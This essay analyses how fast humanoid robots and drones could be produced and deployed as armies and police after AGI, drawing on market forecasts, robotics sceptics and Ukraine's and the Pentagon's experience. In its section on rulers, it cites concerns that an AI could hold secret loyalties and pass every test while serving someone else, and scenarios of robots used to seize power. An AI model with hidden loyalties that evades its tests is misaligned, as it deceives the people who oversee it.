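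Tesla has the widest gap between plans and deliveries. In October, its Fremont line was still at least a year from its planned production rate. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until about the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the robots' hands, durability and AI.

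Tesla also plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 robots would practise tasks to produce training data. That would be close to the number *AI 2027* assumes several technology companies will have by 2027. Counts of robots sold to customers would leave these robots out, so shipments could understate how many robots a country can make.

### What the robots do

In 2025, more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). The mix has begun to change. Counterpoint Research estimated that entertainment, data production and research made up just over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and guiding and serving visitors another 19%. Manufacturing made up 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

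Smart Analytics Global's breakdown is very different from Counterpoint's, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently. For example, a humanoid that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers could count as either entertainment or commercial use. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful here because a robot's ability to dance is poor evidence that it could guard a checkpoint.

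Shops, theme parks and other public places drove the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot could have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and Galbot's robots have moved from trials to regular work in pharmacies. Most factory and warehouse projects are still trials, although Infox.ru reports that Counterpoint's analysts expect wider use in the first half of 2027.

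Shipment counts don't measure how much of this work the robots do without help. In a June demonstration by the company Flexion, a humanoid completed a four-minute task from a single spoken or written instruction, with no human assistance. A guard's eight-hour shift is 120 times as long and much less predictable. *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that most robots used outside entertainment and research operate in controlled settings, and that only a minority of buyers are satisfied with what they can buy.

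Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoid robots from the start of 2025 to September 2026, according to Counterpoint. This output is a better measure of factory and supplier capacity than of a usable force. Better software from AGI might make some of these robots capable very quickly, but those with poor hands or short working lives would still need replacing.

### Forecasts that leave out AGI

Banks and market researchers publish forecasts for investors, and the ones below describe an ordinary growing market. None assumes AGI.

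| Forecast | Covers | 2026 | 2030 | Doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, March 2026 | World | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 13 months |
| Smart Analytics Global, August 2026 | World | 60,000 | 500,000 | 16 months |
| Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | China | 28,000 | 262,000 | 15 months |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | China | 50,000 | 446,000 | 15 months |

Bank of America expects ageing populations, labour shortages, rising wages and high staff turnover to make humanoids worth buying even before they fully match human ability (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). It forecasts 3 billion humanoids in use by 2060, 62% of them in homes. A forecast based on demographics may be a sensible guide to how many robots the world will be making when AGI arrives, but it can't be used to estimate how much faster factories would expand afterwards.

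Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 robot shipments in 2026 is probably too high. Reaching it would require 52,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, more than three times the third-quarter figure. The year's total will be about 54,000 if the fourth quarter matches the third, or about 59,000 if growth continues at its recent pace. Counterpoint Research's August forecast of more than 50,000 for the year looks safe.

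Morgan Stanley's forecast, by contrast, was too low. It began the year expecting China's shipments to total 14,000 in 2026, then raised the forecast to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June. The five largest sellers, all Chinese, shipped about 32,000 in the first nine months, more than double the original forecast for the full year. The comparison isn't exact, because Morgan Stanley excludes prototypes and robots that makers use themselves, but those exclusions are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

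Morgan Stanley's June revision multiplied its forecasts for both 2026 and 2030 by about 1.7 or 1.8, so the expected growth between those years hardly changed. In effect, the bank moved its whole forecast about a year earlier. Its analysts had seen humanoids move from demonstrations to commercial use sooner than they expected. The Next Web warns that a forecast that doubles twice in six months could fall just as quickly. More than 150 Chinese firms are competing for customers, and the government has supported them with cheap land and easy loans, so some of today's capacity may belong to companies that won't survive.

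An earlier prediction about how humanoids would be used has so far been less accurate than the predictions about their numbers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car-making accounting for 72% of that year's installations. At the third-quarter pace, the total would pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. But factories and warehouses received only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within a year or so to reach 72%.

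Ordinary market growth wouldn't produce a large robot army by 2030 unless armed forces took an unusually large share of the robots. If output grew smoothly between Bank of America's figures for 2026 and 2030, the world would make about 2.4 million humanoids over those five years. If armed forces took 5% of them, they would have about 120,000, less than a tenth of America's active-duty headcount. They would need about half, or 1.2 million, to come close to matching that headcount.

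Money alone probably wouldn't prevent a government from buying 1.3 million humanoid robots. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025 and could cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Even at the 2025 price, parts for 1.3 million robots would cost about $46 billion. Western pilot models cost $90,000 to $100,000 each to build, so the same number would cost $117 billion to $130 billion. Robots tough enough for combat would cost more, but mass production should lower the price.

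Forecasts differ more over longer periods. The Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) cites Omdia's forecast of about 2.6 million humanoids a year worldwide in 2035, while tech360.tv reports that Morgan Stanley expected the same number in China alone. In Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids*, the analyst Adam Jonas expected adoption to be "relatively slow until the mid-2030s" and then much faster, with more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050.

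These differences affect the lag less than their size suggests. Suppose AGI arrived at the end of 2030 instead of the end of 2027, and humanoid output had by then reached between 450,000 and 1.2 million a year. Growth from that level would need between one and two and a half fewer doublings than growth from 200,000. If output doubled every six months after AGI, the growth part of the lag would be about seven to 15 months shorter.

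## Estimates that put mass deployment a decade or more after AGI

Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year in under five years depends on converting the world's car factories. Without that conversion, he expected a much longer wait, because large industries typically take decades to build. He told one reader that a standard path would take 20 to 30 years at the long end.

That path starts when robots become capable and assumes no help from advanced AI. If output grew steadily from 10,000 robots a year to a billion over 20 to 30 years, it would double every 14 to 22 months. If output instead started at the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière expect by the end of 2027, grew at the same rate, and one robot in twenty went to the armed forces, the military's robots would match America's active-duty headcount after seven and a half to ten years. If half went to the armed forces,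 it would take about four to five years. So even if robots take a generation to spread through the economy, a large robot army could exist within a decade of capable robots.

### Which long estimates measure the lag?

Some of the longest estimates in this debate are about when AGI will arrive. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and cites the economist William Nordhaus as thinking that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

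A late date for AGI doesn't imply a long lag between AGI and mass deployment. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expected explosive economic growth. Someone who shared their views might expect a robot army in the 2040s, only a few years after AGI.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* comes closer to estimating the lag. In it, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They debated when AI would become self-sufficient, meaning AI systems and their machines could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

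These forecasts measure time from the present, not from AGI, and self-sufficiency requires far more than an army does, including mines and chip factories that run without people. But Lee also estimated two gaps closer to the lag between AGI and mass deployment. He expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body and 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He also thought AI could run a whole society by directing people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people can.

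| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, standard path | Robots able to do many physical jobs | About a billion robots a year | 20–30 |
| Lee, scale-up | Prototype with human physical abilities | 100 million to a billion robots | 10–20 |
| Lee, after AI direction | AI able to run a society using human labour | Robots that can affordably do everything people can | 10 or more |

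Only the estimate in the last row starts from something like AGI. The other two could understate the lag because they leave out the time between AGI and capable robots, or overstate it because they include little help from AI. Todd's guess at the speed-up from superintelligence would cut the 20 to 30 years to between 2 and 15.

Lee's scale-up also ends with far more robots than an army needs. If the stock grew steadily from 10,000 to the numbers Lee gives, and the armed forces had one robot in twenty, their robots would match the number of active-duty US troops within 7 to 17 years of the prototype. If they had half of all robots, this would take 5 to 12 years.

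### Is physical work harder for AI?

The usual argument for a long gap between AGI and capable robots is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find seeing, walking and handling objects harder than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's economic model of growth after AGI. The original model assumed that every type of task costs the same to automate, but the new version makes physical tasks more expensive because they need more computing power. AI could then replace office workers well before it became affordable to run robots in place of manual workers.

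The length of that delay depends on how quickly computing costs fall. Todd estimated that running a robot's AI might at first cost as much as $10 an hour, and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the cost would fall below two cents an hour in six years. If controlling a robot took 100 times as much computing as office work, better algorithms would offset the difference in a little over four years. AGI improving its own algorithms should shorten that time, so computing costs alone are a weak reason to expect a decade's delay.

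*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the website of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* project, rejects the paradox as a forecasting tool. It says the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and argues that using it to forecast has produced false comfort about robotics. It also predicts that people will take a long time to adopt whatever AI can do. Someone who accepted both points would expect capable robots to arrive with little warning and then spread slowly.

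### Hands and touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In support, he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

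Brooks thinks robot makers are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure planned to train their robots mainly on video of people working, which doesn't record what their hands feel. He thinks speech recognition and image labelling succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures without losing the important information. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch.

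One reader pointed out that sceptics once made a similar argument about language. They thought a machine couldn't master words without experiencing the things they refer to, but language models became fluent from text alone. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and gave the example of finding an object by feel inside a bag.

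Cotra suspected that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and asked whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle would be cost, which mass production tends to reduce. Denain and Rivière note that better software often makes up for simple hardware, as when the company Physical Intelligence did high-precision work with basic grippers.

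AGI would probably help most with robot control. It could also design better touch sensors, but somebody would still have to make them and test how long they last. Brooks reports that no one has yet built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. His ten-year estimate includes time for research, solid laboratory demonstrations and turning those into products. AGI could shorten the research much more than the endurance tests.

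### Could AGI make up for the missing data?

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. But the largest reported robot dataset, which pairs video with the robot's movements, covers only about one year.

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, sees problems with training robots on online video or in simulation. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers struggle to recover exact finger movements from flat pictures. Simulations work well for training robots to fly or walk, but often fail for handling objects, because tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass. These problems are less of an obstacle to an army of drones and four-legged robots than to one of humanoids.

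The 100,000 years measure total experience, so a large fleet could collect them quickly. Working around the clock, 100,000 robots would record that much in a year, and the 10,000 to 20,000 robots in Tesla's planned training academy would need five to ten years. Goldberg proposes putting robots to work in narrow jobs and letting them learn as they go. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Training a general-purpose robot would require much more varied data, since a robot learns little about dressing a wound from sorting more packages.

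AGI might also need much less data. A 20-year-old has learned to use their hands from at most 20 years of experience, one five-thousandth of Goldberg's figure, though evolution gave them a head start. A thousand robots could gather 20 years of experience in about a week. Kokotajlo told Patel that AI's inefficient use of data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated AI research. If he is right, the data shortage could delay AGI but would add little to the time between AGI and mass deployment.

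*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports a discussion in which three researchers considered why AI abilities might not have exploded by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark while a lasting gap between simulation and reality kept it out of the physical world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might surpass top human experts at all computer-based work in three or four years. If both things happened, at least six years would pass between AGI and capable robots, and scaling up production would take more time.

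### Reliability

Lee's doubts come largely from watching a much simpler machine, Starship's delivery robot, which is a box on wheels that travels at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he visited the robots and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and low profit margins slowed their spread. A humanoid could have the same problems on a larger scale if, for example, an elbow motor wore out every week.

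An army could tolerate poor reliability better than most businesses, but only if it could repair the robots. If each robot broke after a week of work and took another week to repair, an army would need 2.6 million robots to keep 1.3 million in service, which is only one extra doubling. If no one could repair them, it would need 68 million new ones a year. A force of 10,000 would need 20,000 robots with repairs, or 520,000 new ones a year without them. Lee himself said that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down weekly.

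Software reliability is a separate problem. Lee recalled that ten years earlier Waymo's cars already handled 99% of cases correctly, and that no one could predict how long they would take to reach 99.99%. The cars still sometimes need human help. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that replies came late and waiting cars blocked the streets, and a war would constantly cause similar surges in requests.

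AGI would solve much of this second problem, because it could answer the requests itself as long as the communication links kept working. It could also run tests in parallel. About 30,000 attempts without a failure are needed to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand robots, each making one attempt an hour, would finish in 30 hours.

Wear takes longer to test. Brooks mentions that an Oregon factory retired one of his company's Sawyer robots after 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous running. Running a thousand new robots for a day wouldn't show what happens to a joint in its third year. Engineers can speed up such tests by overloading parts, but they have to guess correctly which parts will fail and how. A government in a hurry could skip the long tests and replace whatever broke, but some robots would fail in the field.

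### Approval and resistance

Full-size walking robots are also dangerous to stand near. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away, because a falling humanoid's motors can swing its metal legs with great force. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight and the energy it needs to keep its balance by at least eight. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but cutting a walking robot's power may make it fall over. Brooks doesn't expect regulators to certify such machines to work among people until someone invents a safer design.

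A commenter writing as one of the makers of Digit, Agility's humanoid, called 24 months a conservative estimate for making an industrial humanoid that could work safely outside a fenced area. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. The forecast can be checked in late 2027.

AGI might find a safer way for robots to walk, and designers can already avoid part of the problem by using wheels. A regulator might still want many months of experience with the new machine. Armies could use robots in places their own people avoid, while police robots would have to work near the public.

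Todd expects some institutions to require robots to outperform people, which could limit demand for some years, and thinks a massive public backlash could lead to bans on many uses of robots. AGI could make robots safer, but it couldn't by itself make people want them. These obstacles would matter most for robots in homes and hospitals. They could also limit robot armies indirectly, because a smaller civilian market would leave fewer factories and suppliers to draw on.

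### Slow adoption

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that useful technology spreads slowly even after it works. Software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, even though copying it costs nothing. Hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. Brooks first heard a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a German motorway, and rode in a Waymo predecessor in 2012. Waymo is now licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

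A reader asked whether AI might shorten these cycles to perhaps 10 years. Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. The historical record supports his caution, but every case in it depended on human engineers and managers, so it can't show how fast AGI would work. The record also includes long periods when the machines weren't good enough. For example, most of the years since 1987 went into making self-driving cars work, and a lag measured from the arrival of capable robots would exclude those years.

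A more useful comparison is Brooks's best example of fast growth, the launch rate of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. He considers that very high for any complex technology. If humanoid output grew that quickly from 200,000 a year and the armed forces received one robot in twenty, they would take about 12 years to acquire as many robots as America has active-duty troops. If they received half the robots, they would take about five years. But humanoid shipments have recently grown several times faster, and American aircraft production did too during the Second World War.

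The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to force people to rebuild many of their institutions, and says there is no good answer to how long this will take. He calls the idea that it could all happen in the next year or two "very, very, very wrong". Cowen may well be right about universities and film studios, but an army could deploy robots before those institutions are rebuilt.

Lee also expects slow adoption because specialised machines can do 95% to 99% of many jobs more cheaply than a humanoid can, so a company may prefer to buy one and hire a person for the rest. Those people would be spread across many mines, building sites and telephone poles. This would delay an economy without human workers, but it needn't delay a robot army much, since the factories making the robots could keep their human staff.

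Some of those staff have skills nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. During a robot build-up, the experienced workers would still be available to teach the AI, so Lee's example is a better argument against early self-sufficiency than against an early robot army.

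### Forecasting questions

Forecasting sites give shorter times than Brooks or Lee, though their questions aren't about the lag between AGI and mass deployment. In the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*, participants forecast whether companies will sell a robot for under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
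|---|---|---|---|
| Video-taught general-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | 112 | July 2026 |
| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| How many humanoids will companies sell for domestic tasks before 2031? | 3.47 million | 23 | October 2025 |
| Reliable general household robot before 2030? | 49% | – | December 2025 |

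The second and third rows come from the Metaculus questions *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024). The last row comes from a prediction market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*.

The first forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% nine months later. Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the answer depends mostly on whether they can learn.

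The forecast for building a computer is more relevant to dexterity, because the job involves small parts and millimetre precision. Its date, August 2030, is about two years after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder. This suggests a short gap between advanced AI and capable robot hands, but the comparison combines forecasts from different people, and 19 forecasters are a small sample.

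The sales forecast looks too high. It covers only domestic robots, yet it exceeds the 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes that Bank of America's figures imply for 2026 to 2030.

### How earlier predictions have fared

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks checked his forecasts against the robots of mid-2026. In 2018 he had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He now considers that prediction settled because he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of these tasks. He reached the same verdict on robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house. His prediction about dexterous hands, which he expected no earlier than 2030 and hoped for by 2040, remains undecided.

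This is a good record, but a prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is wrong only if progress is unexpectedly fast. Such forecasts are better evidence against the optimists of 2018 than for any particular later date. Brooks also admits that he didn't foresee Falcon 9's growth.

Some recent progress in robotics counts against Brooks's more recent claims. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids from the companies making the boldest promises had not been shown doing practical work. Most factory projects are still trials, but Galbot's pharmacy robots now do regular work. These robots could prove Brooks's ten-year prediction wrong if they are profitable and he counts handling packages as minimal dexterity.

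The optimists' predictions are mostly too recent to judge. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a "few-years-away problem". Brooks cites a robot company's chief executive who predicted humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière's plausible path after a demand shock would produce only 4.5 to 7.5 million worldwide by the end of 2030.

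Two tests of these estimates should come sooner. Erdil told Patel that he expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be real progress, but Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson points out that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force and no sense of touch. He has proposed harder tasks, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments are already rising quickly, but many of the robots go to entertainers and researchers, who can put up with frequent repairs.

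## Whether armies and police would be automated on one timeline

Most of the forecasts so far give a date for an army, a production rate or a stock of robots. None gives a separate date for robotic police, and few discuss policing. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using millions of robots to enforce the law, and assumes they would arrive with the robot army. Davidson pictured a million drones following people around, which would be a kind of police work. *AI 2027* describes AI surveillance and a loyal AI security service, but no machines on patrol. The growth models and the counts of factories and parts concern production, so they would apply equally to either force.

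Forethought describes how a robot army could also act as a police force. In one of its illustrative scenarios, a president hacks into the army's robots and uses them to impose martial law. In another, a chief executive orders a workforce of general-purpose robots to build tiny drones, thousands of which then patrol the capital and put down any resistance. If robots can be repurposed this way, whoever automates an army could have robotic police the same day. But police also investigate crimes such as burglary, and robots that can keep people off the streets might be useless for that.

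### The case for one timeline

Armies and police forces would buy robots made in the same factories with the same reducers, motors and chips. Much of the software would also work for both. An AI that could steer a robot through a ruined building under fire could presumably steer one through an ordinary building in peacetime.

Police would be slightly easier to supply with robots than the military. The United States has about 752,000 police officers by the FBI's count and 1.3 million active-duty troops. If both forces received the same share of robots, and each robot replaced one person, the police would have enough about 0.8 of a doubling sooner, which is five months if the robot stock doubles every six months and nine or ten months if it doubles every year.

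The order could reverse if police robots needed very dexterous hands and military robots didn't. Such hands might cut the number of humanoids that today's supply of reducers allows from 500,000 a year to about 210,000, and production would have to double about one and a quarter more times to make up the difference. The police would then have enough robots three to six months after the army. In either order, the two dates would be within a year of each other if manufacturing were the only constraint.

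Governments could also move machines from one force to the other. Forethought warns that a machine's intended purpose matters less than what it can do, and would apply similar safeguards to general-purpose robots that could quickly be turned into a military force. In July 2016, for example, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

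An earlier transfer of military equipment to police took longer. In 2007, Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, made it a priority to get mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense, and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, credit him with getting tens of thousands of them into service. The Pentagon began giving surplus vehicles to American police in 2013, and police had more than 400 by mid-2014. The vehicles needed little alteration, so most of the six-year delay came from the army needing them first. Robots might reach the police faster if factories could supply both forces at once.

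### The case for two

Fear of being conquered by a foreign rival could push an army to automate quickly. Criminals with their own drones or robots would put some pressure on police to automate too, but a city wouldn't risk conquest if its police waited five years.

Armies and police also do different work. A drone that destroys a truck has to find it, reach it and explode. An arrest should end with a living person in custody, so a machine making one has to judge how much force to use, hold someone who is struggling, and stop when they give up. In a crowd, most of the people around the machine may be doing nothing illegal.

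Armies can tolerate many more robot failures than police forces can. The Pentagon calls its cheap drones "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them. When a police robot fails, it may harm a bystander, who can sue the city and vote against the mayor.

This argument is weaker for a complete robot army. Soldiers also run checkpoints, guard prisoners and control occupied cities, so a force that replaced them entirely would need most of the skills police need. The expected gap therefore depends on the definition of a robot army. A force of drones and armed vehicles could arrive long before robotic police, while machines that could do everything an infantry battalion does might be nearly ready for police work.

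The law could still keep military and police robots separate. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the federal government from using the army to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, lets a president send troops against a rebellion. To use army robots for everyday policing, the government would need new legislation or would have to give the robots to the police.

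### Why a ruler might start at home

A ruler who expects a coup may have more to fear from their own guards than from a foreign army. Human guards can desert or change sides, and Forethought regards people's reluctance to obey illegal orders as one of the main historical checks on power. Such a ruler might want robots for internal security before the army, even if foreign rivals were slow to adopt them.

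A ruler's personal guard could need only a few thousand machines, about the number of soldiers in a few battalions, so the ruler wouldn't have to wait for mass production. Forethought suggests that a head of state could abuse military procurement to build one. Automation could also begin without robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and with cheap AI they could watch far more people and bring far more cases against political opponents.

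One reason for such a ruler to hesitate is that creating a new guard can provoke the army it is meant to restrain. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that armed units outside the regular army make coups less likely to succeed, but that setting them up can prompt officers to attempt one. Officers who learned that robots would soon replace them would have a strong reason to attempt a coup before that happened.

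The ruler would also have to trust whoever built the AI. Forethought worries that an AI could have secret loyalties, passing every test while serving someone else, and expects these to be very hard to detect. A dictator without a trusted AI company might feel safer with a smaller number of loyal officers directed by AI.

Still, the order could differ between countries. In a podcast, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in very fast industrial growth. If they do, the first country with millions of robots could also have few legal obstacles to using them on its own people.

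### What Ukraine's army has automated

Ukraine offers the best evidence of how quickly an army can adopt robots when it has to. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, or about 1,000 a day, up from 7,511 in January. The monthly total doubled roughly every four and a half months. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion that operates ground robots.

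The figures may slightly overstate the growth because they come from a system that gives units points for each mission they log. Units can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to log more of their missions. But orders for new machines are also large. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* reports that Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of 2026, or over 100 a day.

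Russian drones created this demand by making the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The vast majority of the missions are supply runs, but the robots also evacuate wounded soldiers, lay and clear mines, launch drones and carry out attacks. People still control most of them remotely, so the robots are a long way from being a force that could do without human soldiers.

Aerial drones are far more numerous. In July, President Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. An output of 10 million a year is more than seven drones for every American on active duty.

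Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency has received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and has ordered 5.5 times as many. That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries to one agency rather than national production. Even so, growth by a factor of 3.7 in a year would fall between the wartime rates for American fighters and tanks, and Ukraine achieved it without AGI.

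Replacing infantry with robots is going less well. In early November, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed ground robots, without soldiers, to attack Russian positions near the town of Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among the robots' weapons. Russian drones defeated the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is making tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. That is possible, but this failure suggests that ground robots can't take territory alone until they have protection from drones, which building more of them won't provide.

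Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*), but the Ukrainian General Staff's tally is only 3,213 since 2022. A robot that is hit isn't always destroyed, which might explain part of the difference. The losses reportedly force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. An army at war therefore needs a steady supply of replacement robots, which estimates based only on matching a human headcount leave out.

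### How slowly the Pentagon buys weapons

The United States tried to adopt drones quickly while it was not at war itself. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. It hoped their numbers would offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defense official said that only hundreds were in service by the deadline.

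Officials gave the trade publication MeriTalk a more favourable account, saying Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. The two accounts agree that hundreds were delivered. Ukraine orders that many ground robots in less than ten days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Replicator bought more sophisticated machines, such as the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

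The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman, who helped create the programme, argue that its purpose, approach and funding have continued under the new administration. If they are right, the Pentagon is late in meeting its target but has not abandoned it. The delay is still a reason to doubt that peacetime armies will adopt robots on schedule.

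Larger weapons take much longer. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and it expects that average to rise. The Pentagon also has a faster route that is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with technologies that weren't ready.

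These delays could easily last longer than it takes to build the robots. At the output Denain and Rivière consider plausible after a demand shock, an armed force that received one in every twenty robots would take 3.9 to 4.6 years to acquire as many robots as America has active-duty troops. A five-year purchasing programme that began at the same time would finish slightly after that point, and a 12-year programme would finish seven or eight years after it.

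Twelve years is probably too pessimistic for robots, since the average comes from the Pentagon's costliest programmes. The mine-resistant vehicles are a better guide to what is possible. That programme used proven technology, set few requirements, and tested vehicles while factories were making them. It also had an almost unlimited budget and constant support from senior leaders, which its manager thought most programmes could never copy. If companies had already sold millions of working robots, an army could buy them in much the same way. A robot designed specifically for combat would be more like the programmes GAO criticises.

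AGI would remove some of the delay. Hicks and Sherman blame staff shortages, poor contract management and slow adoption of software, all of which AI could help with. They also report that a team set up to remove internal obstacles brought selected programmes into service two to four years sooner, on average. This is the organisers' own assessment, but it suggests that ordinary administration adds years of delay. AI couldn't make Congress pass budgets on time, though, and Hicks and Sherman put late budgets near the top of their list of problems.

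Even in *AI 2027*, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026. A small robot army appears in May 2028, so the scenario requires the military to change how it adopts AI within about a year and a half.

The Pentagon now seems to be acting with more urgency. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later, he asked for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That is about 50 times what the Pentagon sought for Replicator over its first three budget years, and slightly more than the $46 billion that parts for 1.3 million humanoids would have cost at 2025 prices.

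So far, little of this money is for robots on the ground. UNITED24 Media puts the Pentagon's commitments to ground robots in 2026 at just over $115 million, and says the Pentagon is pursuing more complex autonomous machines than Ukraine's. The Congressional Research Service also asks how many people the military would need to operate thousands of uncrewed systems. Buying more machines could require more soldiers until AI can run them.

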